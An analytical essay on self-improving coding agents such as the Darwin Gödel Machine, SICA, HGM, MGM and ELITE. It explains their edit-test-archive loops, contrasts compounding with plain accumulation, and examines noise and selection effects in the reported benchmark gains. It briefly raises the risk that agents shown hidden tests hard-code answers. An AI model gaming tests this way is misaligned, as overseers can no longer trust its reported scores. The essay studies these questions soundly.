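# What archive-based self-improving agents suggest about compounding capability growth

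## How archive-based self-improving agents work and what compounding would mean

An archive-based self-improving agent is a program that edits its own source code, runs each edited version on a set of programming tests, and keeps the versions that still work so that later edits can start from any of them. The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), whose score on one benchmark rose from 20% to 50% over a run. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) present it as a step towards AI that improves at an accelerating pace. But several kinds of growth can raise a score, and not all of them make the next improvement easier.

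### The parts of a coding agent

Such a system is built around a large language model, called the base model, which is a neural network that has learned from a great deal of text and code how to continue a text. On its own, the base model only takes in text and produces text. It cannot keep files, run programs or carry anything over from one call to the next, so engineers surround it with ordinary software called the scaffold. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ stands for the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and Σ for the scaffold. The scaffold consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic, meaning the rules that decide which call or tool comes next.

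An agent can improve through training, which changes θ and is slow and expensive, or through edits to its prompts and Python files, which change Σ and are quicker and easy to undo. The DGM changes only Σ and keeps its base models' weights frozen during a run.

A coding agent is an agent with tools to read, write and execute code. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept their starting agent simple, with only two tools and a single prompt. One tool ran shell commands, and the other could display or overwrite a whole file but not edit part of one. The prompt gave the code's location, a description of the problem and instructions for running the tests. The DGM then found improvements that a working programmer would recognise, such as an editing tool that replaces a single string, or a routine that makes several attempts at a task and has a model pick the best.

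Three benchmarks matter here. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each from a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent sees the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to produce a change that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI selected the 500 tasks with the help of expert reviewers, but stopped reporting scores on them in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company stopped because many of the tests reject correct solutions and every frontier model it examined had seen some of the tasks in training.

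SWE-bench Pro is built the same way, but its tasks are longer and more realistic. Its public part has 731 tasks. OpenAI first recommended it as the replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after an audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Polyglot covers several programming languages, including C++, Rust and Python, and most of its tasks require writing a solution from scratch in a single file. Its developer uses it to test Aider, a coding assistant. The DGM experiments used SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot.

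### The loop, step by step

A run starts with only the bare agent and its score in the archive. Each iteration adds one attempt at a new agent, and the published runs lasted 80 iterations.

The first job is to choose a parent. Any agent in the archive with a score short of perfect is eligible, and each gets a weight:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the share of benchmark tasks the agent solved and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The left-hand factor rises steeply with the agent's score, from 0.047 at 20% to 0.5 at 50%. The right-hand factor lowers the weight of agents that already have many working children. Once the 50% agent has nine, its weight has dropped to 0.05, and it is about as likely to be selected as a 20% agent with none. Every eligible agent always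 has some chance of selection.

The next step is to diagnose what the parent did wrong. The paper's main text says the parent analyses its own logs and proposes the next feature, but in the implementation a separate model, OpenAI's o1, does this. Zhang and colleagues chose o1 because it reasoned better than the alternatives at the time. Its prompt contains the parent's source code, the log of a task the parent failed, the patch it produced, the hidden tests and the test results. o1 must then propose one improvement, written as a GitHub issue, that helps with coding in general and not just with that task. Showing o1 the hidden tests could lead to hard-coded answers, but Zhang and colleagues checked logs and modifications by hand and found none.

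The parent then receives the issue much as it would a benchmark task, except that the repository is its own code. It writes the change, and the changed code is the child agent.

The DGM first gives each new agent, or child, ten easy tasks to check that it compiles and can edit a codebase. In the SWE-bench run, only 51.3% of children kept that basic ability. The DGM discards the rest because they can neither solve tasks nor modify themselves again. On SWE-bench, it tests the survivors on 50 more tasks, and a child that solves over 40% of the 60 so far and ranks in the archive's top two gets another 140. Scores in the same archive therefore rest on very different amounts of testing.

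Finally the child goes into the archive with its score, whether or not it beat its parent, and the loop begins again.

In the published version, the DGM cannot change the base model's weights, the rules for selecting parents and maintaining the archive, or the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues define self-improvement as a change to the agent's own code and explicitly exclude the exploration process from that definition. They list retraining the model and making the exploration process modifiable as future work. The o1 diagnosis is also a separate step. The loop therefore improves the scaffold that carries out edits. People chose the measure of success, the rule for which agent edits next and the procedure for deciding what needs fixing, and these stay fixed throughout the run.

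### Where the idea comes from

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The argument needs a premise about how much better the next machine would be. The philosopher David Chalmers later supplied one, which he called the proportionality thesis. Under this thesis, within a certain class of systems, a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design (quoted in Yudkowsky 2013, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*). Much of the later debate is about whether the thesis is true, and for which systems.

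The other half of the DGM's name comes from *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003). A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that making the rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. Its initial code therefore includes axioms about its hardware, environment, goal and own program, and a procedure that searches for such proofs and can itself be rewritten. The comparison counts every better rewrite the machine might find later if it left the code as it is, so a rewrite that passes the test is the best one available relative to the machine's resources and its initial way of searching, rather than just an improvement on the current code.

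Schmidhuber's machine has to ignore every improvement it cannot prove, however good. For an agent with a language model inside, that would be nearly all of them. Zhang and colleagues point out that whether a new tool for running tests helps, for example, depends on the task and on how the model was trained, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. So they replaced the proof with a benchmark run. This makes the system possible to build, but the result is no longer certain, and it covers less. Schmidhuber's proof applies to the machine's whole future, including later rewrites, while a benchmark score estimates how well the agent solves today's tasks. Something else has to connect that score to the agent's ability to make further improvements.

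The direct predecessor is Automated Design of Agentic Systems, or ADAS (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024). A "meta agent" running on GPT-4 wrote new agents in code, tested them and stored them with their scores in an archive, which it consulted before writing the next one. The new agents ran on the weaker GPT-3.5 and solved logic puzzles, mathematics and reading questions. They improved over the search, but the meta agent stayed the same because nothing was editing it. Hu and colleagues left its improvement to future work.

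The DGM takes up that suggestion. In its pseudocode, a child is *p.modify(p)*, which means the parent p edits itself. In a variant similar to ADAS, the child is *g₀.modify(p)*, where the starting agent g₀ always does the editing. The question of compounding is whether replacing g₀ with p as the editor makes a difference, and how large that difference is.

### What the archive is for

The simplest search, which keeps only the best agent so far, can discard changes that become useful later. In one ADAS search on ARC, a set of visual logic puzzles, the best agent used a complex feedback routine that combined ideas from iterations 5, 11 and 12, none of which had brought a high score at the time. Similarly, the ancestors of the DGM's best SWE-bench agent include two agents, at iterations 4 and 56, that did worse than their parents. Sakana AI, which developed the DGM with Jeff Clune's laboratory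 at the University of British Columbia, argues in its announcement, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, that simple hill-climbing might have discarded ancestors whose descendants made the largest advances.

Metaproductivity is an agent's capacity to produce good descendants, as distinct from its own score. An agent can have it for two different reasons. Its descendants may inherit a half-working feature in its code that some later edit completes, or the agent may be unusually good at editing. Stories about stepping stones nearly always describe inheritance, which would work just as well if g₀ did all the editing.

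### Accumulation, compounding and acceleration

Accumulation means that later gains build on earlier ones, at whatever rate. Compounding means that gains raise the system's ability to make further gains, so that the same effort yields more than it would have without them. Acceleration means that progress per month increases for any reason, including a bigger budget.

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) formalizes these distinctions and gives an example of accumulation alone. A program has to report whether the number of 1s in a string of bits is odd or even, and the string grows by one bit per task. A program that starts from scratch takes n + 1 steps for a string of n bits. A program that has kept its last answer and its place in the string takes 2 steps, however long the string is. Over ten tasks, that is 20 steps instead of 65. The saving grows with every task, but each new task still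 takes 2 steps, so earlier work helps a great deal without making progress speed up.

Sunehag counts self-improvement as compounding only if the system contributes causally to producing its successor, and the successor can then make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Sunehag measures each improvement against the system that produced it, because a successor may reach a fixed level more easily simply by starting closer to it.

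Suppose an agent improves from 20% to 50% in five rounds, as in the invented figures below. The third column shows how much the original agent would have added in each round if it had edited the same parent instead of the improved agent.

| Route | Points gained per round | Original agent's gain on the same parent | Cost per round | Days per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation only | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | $1,000 throughout | 10 throughout |
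| Compounding | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | $1,000 throughout | 10 throughout |
| Acceleration by spending | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | $1,000 rising to $3,000 | 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 |
| Compounding against rising difficulty | 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 | 10, 6, 3, 1, 0 | $1,000 throughout | 10 throughout |

Every route ends at 50%. Acceleration by spending shows a large speedup when plotted against time, from 0.6 points a day to 3, but each point costs three times as much at the end as at the start, and the editor has not improved. It looks the same as accumulation only when plotted against iterations.

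The last route is the awkward one. Its curve flattens, and most people who saw it would conclude that self-improvement had failed. But the improved agents do better than the original one would have done in every round after the first, and the gains shrink because good changes are getting harder to find. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) calls this second factor "frontier hardness" and models it separately from recursive gain, the help that existing capability gives to further research. Sunehag's criterion would not count this route as compounding, because each agent gains less than its producer did for the same money. By the weaker definition, which compares the improved agent with what would have happened without the improvements, it does count. The two definitions answer different questions. Whether self-modification helps at all is a matter for the weaker one, and Sunehag's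 asks whether it helps enough to outrun the difficulty. (Points on a benchmark are also a poor unit for "comparable" gains, since the tasks left over at 50% are probably harder than the ones an agent solves first.)

Compounding can also fall short of an explosion. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a nuclear pile, where the outcome depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away; slightly above 1, it grows steadily; and well above 1, it explodes. Similarly, if each gain in an agent's performance led to a further gain half its size, an initial gain of 10 points would level off at 20 points in total, and a forecaster could safely ignore the feedback even though it was real.

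Recursive self-improvement is AI improving the process that produces AI, with each improvement aiding the next. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky's writings of the 2000s already reserved the term for changes that expand a system's capacity to improve, as opposed to its performance on tasks. Sunehag requires positive recursive gain along a whole chain of generations, with the same evaluator and the same way of counting work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through a research organisation made up of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers, not only through one program rewriting itself. It also cautions that changing one component does not necessarily improve the system's general research ability, and a scaffold around a frozen model is one component.

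### The assumption that a better coder is a better self-modifier

The DGM replaces Schmidhuber's proof with an assumption, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They assume that a higher benchmark score indicates better coding ability, and that better coding ability means a better ability to self-modify. This is a narrow, testable claim similar to Chalmers's proportionality thesis. Sakana AI is less careful in its announcement, saying that better results on coding challenges mean the system "has also gotten better at improving itself".

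There is a good case for the assumption. Self-modification in the DGM is a coding task, and the agent is given an issue and a repository, just as in a SWE-bench problem. An agent that has acquired a more precise editing tool can use that tool to edit itself. Nearly half of the new agents lost the basic ability to edit code, so there was plenty of room for a more competent editor to do better.

However, o1 decides what to change, and it does not improve during a run. A better coding agent may carry out o1's suggestions more reliably, but its improved skill does not make those suggestions better. It may also implement a feature perfectly without raising its score. The connection between benchmark score and self-editing ability is even weaker on Polyglot, where the agents edited themselves with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but took the benchmark with o3-mini. The score therefore reflects the scaffold combined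 with a model that did none of the self-editing. Polyglot tasks also require writing a single-file solution from scratch, which is not much like modifying an agent's codebase.

The archive is also in slight tension with the assumption that higher benchmark scores indicate greater skill at self-modification. If scores reliably predicted the quality of an agent's descendants, the designers could always pick the top scorer as the parent and discard the rest. They chose not to, and the dips in score along the DGM's own line of descent suggest they were right. The assumption and the archive are compatible if scores predict skill at self-modification only loosely. Finding out how loosely requires experiments that measure the two abilities separately, because the loop's design can't settle it.

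## The improvement curves that have been reported

Between April 2025 and November 2026, researchers published run records for five systems whose agents rewrite their own scaffolds (SICA, the DGM, HGM, MGM and ELITE). All five keep the base model's weights frozen. Some records give the score of every new agent, which can fall as well as rise. Others plot the best score found so far, which never falls, even when many new agents are worse than their parents.

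### Fifteen iterations of SICA

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) is the oldest and most complete of the five records. It lists the scores of all 16 agents in its main run, from the starting agent to iteration 15. Its system, SICA, keeps an archive but always picks the best agent so far to make the next edit, which that agent makes to its own code. The best agent is the one with the highest utility, a weighted sum in which benchmark scores count for half, and low cost and short running time for a quarter each.

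The starting agent was more elaborate than the DGM's. It had sub-agents for coding, problem-solving and reasoning. An overseer, which ran as a separate model process, checked every 30 seconds whether the agent was stuck or off task. But the agent could edit a file only by overwriting the whole file. Most of the system ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the reasoning sub-agent ran on o3-mini.

Robeyns and colleagues gave each new agent four tests. One used a fixed set of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and another used 50 LiveCodeBench questions, which resemble programming contest problems. They built the other two themselves, one for editing files and one for finding where code defines a given name.

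SICA's scores on SWE-bench were 17, 14, 17, 22, 38, 30, 37, 33, 27, 47, 46, 44, 44, 27, 53 and 51%. (These can't be plain pass rates over 50 tasks, since 17% would be eight and a half tasks.) The best score so far rose only four times, at iterations 3, 4, 9 and 14. In between, the scores mostly drifted or dropped, and at iteration 13 they fell from 44% to 27% before jumping to 53%. Some of this is noise, since 50 tasks is a small sample. The drop did less harm than it would have if each agent were built from the previous one, because SICA builds on the agent with the highest utility, whichever iteration it came from.

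Scores on the other three benchmarks rose much less. LiveCodeBench went from 65% to 71%, with a low of 54% at iteration 4, when the SWE-bench score first rose sharply. File editing rose from 82% to 91%, and finding definitions from 35% to 40%. The rise from 17% to 53% that Robeyns and colleagues report in their abstract is therefore for only one of the four benchmarks, measured at its peak.

Robeyns and colleagues also tried SICA on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The curve was nearly flat, and there was little to gain from a better scaffold on these tasks. On its own, o3-mini scored 87% and 79% on the two tests, while the agent system averaged 76%. In many cases the main agent just passed the question to o3-mini. Some edits added crude reasoning steps, and they suspect that these steps interrupted a model that had already learned to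 reason.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's two runs

In the DGM's SWE-bench run, o1 proposed the changes, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the edits and attempted the benchmark tasks. The score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% in 80 iterations, with most of the gain coming early. Zhang and colleagues single out agent 24, which scored 40.5% and became the ancestor of many later improvements. If agents are numbered in the order they were created, at least 20.5 of the 30 points came in the first 24 iterations and at most 9.5 in the other 56, or about 0.85 and 0.17 points per iteration.

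The second run used Polyglot as the benchmark and o3-mini as the model being tested. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on a subset of 50 tasks. Zhang and colleagues then tested the first and best agents on the full benchmark, where the scores were 14.2% and 30.7%. The gain fell from 24 points to 16.5 when most of the tasks had not been used to choose the agent.

### Two changes to the search: HGM and MGM

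The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM; Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) changes how the search chooses parents. It rates an agent by the pass rate of its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. An agent with a mediocre score and successful children can therefore rank above a high scorer whose children perform poorly.

HGM also separates testing from editing. The DGM puts each new agent through at least ten tasks straight away, whereas HGM runs one agent on one task at a time and can go back to an older agent whenever that looks more useful. It creates a new agent only when

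N^α ≥ m

where N is the number of tests so far, m is the number of agents in the archive and α is a setting between 0 and 1. With α at 0.6, for example, 200 tests allow 24 new agents and 800 tests allow about 55. For this reason, researchers usually state the length of an HGM run in tests and not in iterations.

Using GPT-5 mini, HGM's best agent solved 56.67% of 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Wang and colleagues plot the best score against computing time on an axis that begins at 40%. The search started at about that score, so it gained roughly 17 points. In their reruns, the DGM reached 53.33%, two tasks fewer than HGM, and SICA reached 50%, though SICA ran into repeated errors after using 45% of its budget.

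The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) keeps HGM's search but changes the evidence used for each edit. In the DGM and HGM, an edit responds to the log of a single failed task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds two alternatives. The editor may see the same agent's logs from two tasks, which helps distinguish a recurring weakness from a one-off failure, or it may see how an agent from another branch of the archive handled the same task. These comparisons need no extra testing because the logs are already in the archive.

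Liu and colleagues gave MGM and HGM the same starting agent, the same small open-weight model (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) and the same budget of 200 tests and 24 new agents. The starting agent scored 50.8% on a Polyglot subset, which MGM raised to 93.2% and HGM to 77.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, it scored 68.3%, which MGM raised to 78.3% and HGM to 73.3%. Both systems gained about four to five times as many points on Polyglot as on SWE-bench Verified. The choice of tasks, and how much room the starting agent left for improvement, mattered at least as much as the search method.

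In their introduction, Liu and colleagues report a Polyglot gain from 50.8% to 93.3%, citing a chart that mostly shows scores on the full 225 tasks. No whole number of solved tasks out of 225 gives 50.8%, so they are probably comparing a score on a subset with a score on the full benchmark. When they removed MGM's two new kinds of edit one at a time, the score was 79.7% without the comparison across tasks and 74.6% without the comparison across branches. The second score is lower than plain HGM's. Each figure comes from a single run, so luck may explain part of the gaps.

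### Self-improvement without scores

The systems described so far all use benchmark scores to decide which agents to build on, but ELITE (Explore-then-Integrate) does not. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) ran it for ten generations of two stages each.

In the first stage, the base model reads the current agent's source code and a short history of earlier changes, then proposes seven improvements. The current agent implements each one in a separate copy of the code, which produces seven children. A script checks that each child compiles, loads its tools and has changed only allowed files.

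In the second stage, the agent reads summaries of the children that passed and shortlists one to three with compatible changes. It reads their full code, then starts again from the parent's code and writes one new version that combines the useful parts. A stricter script tests the tool calls and the main program flow. If the new version passes, it replaces the parent; otherwise the parent stays for another generation.

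This loop includes no benchmark tasks, so the scripts can reject an agent that doesn't run but not one that runs and codes badly. The base model's knowledge of programming takes the place of the scores. For instance, the model can identify from the source code that a tool doesn't report whether a command failed, and that this is a flaw. ELITE also has no archive. It keeps a single lineage and can't return to an earlier agent, and Ren and colleagues leave adding an archive to future work. ELITE is a useful comparison because whatever it achieves must be possible without either an archive or selection by score.

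ELITE improved its agent nearly as much as the DGM and HGM did. The starting agent had the same two basic tools as the DGM's, and with DeepSeek-V4-Flash it solved 60.0% of a set of 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks. Three runs of ELITE ended at 86.7%, 85.0% and 85.0%, a mean of 85.6%. Ren and colleagues also ran the DGM and HGM three times each from the same starting agent, with about 800 task evaluations per run. The DGM averaged 86.7% and HGM averaged 88.3%. With another base model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE rose from 33.3% to 45.6%, while the DGM reached 50.0% and HGM reached 48.3%.

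The scripts were essential, since three runs without them averaged 59.4%, slightly below the starting agent. Scores do help on the benchmark they come from. A variant that tested all seven children on 30 of the tasks and kept the highest scorer reached 91.7%.

After one of the DeepSeek runs finished, Ren and colleagues scored the agents it had produced along the way. Generation 1 changed nothing because the model failed to put together a usable set of proposals. In generation 2, six of the seven children scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, and the seventh scored 3.3%. The version that combined their changes scored 81.7% and became the first accepted update. The next eight generations produced four more accepted updates, two of them followed by temporary declines, and added a total of 5.0 points, or three tasks out of 60.

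So more than four-fifths of the improvement came in one step, and almost any other step would also have brought a large gain. Six different edits to the bare agent each added at least 16.7 points. A simpler variant of ELITE still reached 81.7%. Its agent made one proposal per generation, so it had nothing to combine or choose between, and it kept the result if it ran. The starting agent evidently had defects that a competent model could find by reading the code.

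The reported scores rose more steadily in a run with a stronger model and a better starting agent. Ren and colleagues applied ELITE to mini-swe-agent, an established coding agent built by people, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the base model. Ten rounds produced six accepted updates. The score rose from 71.7% to 73.3% after the first update, 80.0% after the third and 83.3% after the sixth. They did not score the second, fourth and fifth updates, so a dip could have been missed. The final score was slightly below those of the runs that started from the bare agent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

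### The edits behind the jumps

The largest jumps with a known cause came from better tools for editing and searching code. SICA soon stopped overwriting whole files and began using tools that change a range of lines or apply a list of differences. At iteration 9 it added a tool that finds definitions by parsing Python code, and its SWE-bench score went from 27% to 47%. Robeyns and colleagues note that this tool may have benefited from most of their tasks being in Python.

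In the DGM, agents 6 and 24 were both attempts to make file editing more precise. Agent 6 kept the old command and added parameters for different types of edit, and it scored 23.3%. Agent 24 replaced the command with one that swaps an exact piece of text for another and makes no change if the text is missing or appears more than once. It scored 40.5%. How well the model could use the tool depended on the details of the tool, not only on the idea behind it.

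Zhang and colleagues publish the code changes that led to their best SWE-bench agent, and there are six:

1. Check that a solution changes something other than test files, and try again if it doesn't.
2. View part of a file instead of all of it.
3. Replace an exact piece of text instead of the whole file.
4. Summarise the earlier conversation when it grows too long for the model.
5. Produce up to three solutions, run the tests on each and let a model choose among them.
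6. Show later attempts the earlier ones and their test results, and call on the model as judge only to break ties.

The best Polyglot agent has much the same features, including text replacement and up to three attempts that learn from earlier test results.

Few of these ideas were new. The first change is a sanity check, and any text editor can do the second and third. Zhang and colleagues list self-reflection and memory among the building blocks of hand-built agents, which covers the sixth change and, more loosely, the fourth. The fifth is best-of-N sampling, which means generating several answers and keeping the best. Robeyns and colleagues name it as an early hand-made technique.

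Self-modification took the poorly equipped starting agents in the DGM and SICA to about the level that human engineers had already reached with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The DGM's best agent solved 50.0% of its 200 SWE-bench tasks, while OpenHands, an open-source agent built by people, solved 51.0% of them with the same version of the model. SICA, which used that model for most of its work, finished at 51% on its own set of 50 tasks.

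Some self-improving agents have outperformed hand-built ones. The DGM's best Polyglot agent did far better than Aider, which people had developed and tested against that benchmark for over a year. One of HGM's agents beat SWE-agent on SWE-bench Lite when both used GPT-5 mini. These agents may have combined known techniques better than human designers had, which would be useful even if no single edit was original.

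### The runs side by side

Scores in the table are percentages. A "test" is a single attempt by one agent at one task, and an asterisk marks a mean of three runs.

| System | Base model | Tasks scored | Length of run | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini | 50 SWE-bench Verified | 15 iterations | 17 | 51 (peak 53) |
| SICA | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini | 50 LiveCodeBench | same run | 65 | 71 |
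| DGM | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | up to 200 SWE-bench Verified | 80 iterations | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| DGM | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (edits), o3-mini (tasks) | 50 Polyglot | 80 iterations | 14.0 | 38.0 |
| HGM | GPT-5 mini | 60 SWE-bench Verified | fixed computing budget | about 40 | 56.67 |
| HGM, rerun by Liu and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60 SWE-bench Verified | 200 tests | 68.3 | 73.3 |
| MGM | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60 SWE-bench Verified | 200 tests | 68.3 | 78.3 |
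| HGM, rerun by Liu and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60 Polyglot | 200 tests | 50.8 | 77.9 |
| MGM | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60 Polyglot | 200 tests | 50.8 | 93.2 |
| DGM, rerun by Ren and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60 SWE-bench Pro | 810 tests | 60.0 | 86.7* |
| HGM, rerun by Ren and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60 SWE-bench Pro | 800 tests | 60.0 | 88.3* |
| ELITE | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60 SWE-bench Pro | 10 generations | 60.0 | 85.6* |
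| DGM, rerun by Ren and colleagues | Qwen-3.7-Plus | 60 SWE-bench Pro | 820 tests | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| HGM, rerun by Ren and colleagues | Qwen-3.7-Plus | 60 SWE-bench Pro | 800 tests | 33.3 | 48.3 |
| ELITE | Qwen-3.7-Plus | 60 SWE-bench Pro | 10 generations | 33.3 | 45.6* |
| ELITE on mini-swe-agent | Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 SWE-bench Pro | 10 generations | 71.7 | 83.3 |

Every run ended with a higher score than it started with, and the runs that Robeyns, Zhang, Ren and their colleagues recorded in some detail followed three patterns. ELITE with DeepSeek-V4-Flash made one large jump and then stayed almost level, and the DGM on SWE-bench did the same more slowly. SICA's best score climbed in four steps of 5, 16, 9 and 6 points. The first two steps came in consecutive iterations, and new agents scored much lower after the second and third. ELITE with Claude Opus 5.5 improved gradually, fastest in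 the middle of the run.

None of these curves steepens towards the end. That doesn't rule out compounding, because rising difficulty can hide it. The steep early stretches are weak evidence for compounding because they came in runs whose starting agents couldn't edit part of a file, and fixing a gap like that brings a large gain once. When people had already refined the starting agent, the first accepted update added 1.7 points.

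## How much a few short, noisy runs can establish

Most of the curves in the previous section come from a single run, and most of their scores are based on 50 to 200 tasks. Luck can change scores like these by several points. The total gains in the DGM and SICA runs are too large for luck to explain, but their exact size is uncertain, and the shape of the curves is even more uncertain.

### Three layers of noise

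The first source of noise is the choice of tasks. A benchmark is a sample from a much larger population of programming problems, and the agent might do better or worse on a different 50 tasks. The second is the language model's randomness. The model picks its words partly by chance, so it may solve a task once and fail it the next time. The third is the search. A second run from the same starting agent would select different parents and try different edits, and it might never find the edit that mattered most in the first run.

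For an agent that solves a share p of n tasks, with one attempt at each, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a benchmark score is roughly how far the measured score typically lies from the score the agent would get on unlimited similar tasks. For a score of 50%, the standard error is 7.1 points on 50 tasks, 3.5 on 200 and 2.2 on 500. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a score of 50% on 50 tasks is compatible with a true score anywhere from 36% to 64%.

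The standard error formula covers both the choice of tasks and the model's randomness. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these data noise and prediction noise, and their variances add up to the total variance. Suppose an agent scores 50% because it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. Retesting it on the same tasks gives the same score, so all the noise comes from which tasks the researchers picked. If it instead has an even chance of solving every task, all the noise comes from the model. The standard error on 50 tasks is 7.1 points in both cases.

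Real agents fall in between. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested 12 combinations of model, scaffold and settings ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Although nothing changed between repeats, each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. One agent averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between repeats. The formula gives a total standard deviation of 2.1 points for that score, so the model's randomness made up about half the variance. On 60 tasks, the same randomness would produce a standard deviation of about 4.3 points between repeats.

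Setting the model's temperature to zero, which in theory makes it always choose the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), did not remove the variation. In two such attempts at one task, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one attempt continued with "search", looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place. The other continued with "check", searched the whole directory and solved the task.

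The formula also assumes that the tasks are a random sample, and the DGM's were not. SWE-bench Verified draws on 12 projects, but the DGM's 200 tasks come from only three, with 153 from Django, 25 from Sphinx and 22 from Astropy. The first 60, which HGM also used, come only from Django and Sphinx. Zhang and colleagues based 50 of those on a smaller version of the benchmark that is meant to be representative. Even so, an edit that suits Django would look like a general improvement, so the standard errors understate the uncertainty in using these scores to estimate performance on the full benchmark.

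### The best of many agents

A run produces dozens of agents, and its headline score comes from the one that scored highest. That agent is probably better and probably luckier than average.

About 41 of the DGM's 80 new agents on SWE-bench could still edit code. Imagine 40 working agents that all truly solve 20% of tasks, so that self-modification has achieved nothing, and give each of them 60 tasks. The standard error is 5.2 points. The highest of 40 random draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the best agent will appear to score about

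20 + 2.16 × 5.2 ≈ 31%

That is a gain of 11 points from selection alone.

When the agents really do differ, choosing the highest scorer finds a better agent but exaggerates how much better it is. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the average overstatement on a fresh set of tasks as

(1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, κ is the 2.16 from the example above (it depends on the number of candidates), and h² is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between agents. With 40 equal agents, h² is zero. If real differences added as much variance as noise does, h² would be one half and σ would rise to 7.3 points. The winner's measured score would then be about 36%, and its true solve rate about 28%.

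These figures are somewhat high because agents in the same run face the same tasks. An easy set of tasks raises every agent's score, so it doesn't help any one of them win. If half the variance in the first example came from the tasks, the best of the 40 equal agents would appear to score 28% instead of 31%. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured the effect in AutoML, where software tries many machine-learning models and keeps the best. The actual overstatement was 0.27 points, compared with a simple upper bound of 1.30. Shared test items were an important reason for the gap, though part of it arose because the two figures measure slightly different things. In another set of experiments, *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that the best candidate's score was too high by 1.5 points with 3 candidates and 4.0 points with 50.

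The DGM's gain of 30 points on SWE-bench is well beyond any of these figures. If each of 40 agents truly solved 20% of tasks, the chance that any of them would solve half of 60 tasks is below 1 in 100,000. SICA's rise from 17% to a peak of 53% is also too large to be explained by chance alone, since the best of 16 agents that each truly solve 17% of tasks would score about 26% on 50 tasks.

The DGM's staged testing gives some further protection. Agents qualify for the full 200 tasks by doing well on the first 60, so luck on those 60 helps an agent get through, but the other 140 are new to it. If luck added 11 points on the first 60, it would add only 3.3 points to the score on all 200. (Choosing the best of the agents that reached the last stage adds a little more.)

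Staging also makes some points on the curve less precise than others. Agent 6's score of 23.3% must be 14 tasks out of 60, which is two more than an agent scoring 20% would solve, and its standard error is 5.5 points. Agent 24's score of 40.5% is 81 tasks out of 200, with a standard error of 3.5 points. The jump to agent 24 is much too big to be noise, but nobody could tell from these scores whether agent 6 was better than the starting agent.

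### The Polyglot retest

Zhang and colleagues retested their Polyglot agents on all 225 tasks, which provides a natural check on the selection effect. The gain shrank by almost a third, from 24.0 points on the 50 search tasks to 16.5 on the full set. Nearly all of the drop came from the best agent, whose score fell by 7.3 points, while the starting agent's score barely changed.

The starting agent's score held steady, which suggests that the 50 tasks were not unusually easy. The winner's score dropped about as much as one would expect if it had been both good and lucky, although a single case can't prove that luck caused the drop.

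Even 16.5 points may be slightly too high, since the full benchmark includes the 50 tasks that Zhang and colleagues used to choose the winner. If both agents repeated their earlier results on those tasks, they solved 28.6% and 14.3% of the other 175, a gain of 14.3 points. But the improvement is clearly real. If the two scores on the full benchmark are independent, the gain has a standard error of 3.9 points and a 95% interval from about 9 to 24 points.

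HGM's largest experiment found a smaller gain, but on a larger test. Wang and colleagues ran HGM on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with 8,000 evaluations in total, and the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. That 8.2-point gain would be within the noise on 60 tasks, but on 500 it is 2.6 standard errors. This is good evidence of an improvement, though weaker than it looks because the winning agent was chosen from a large pool of candidates.

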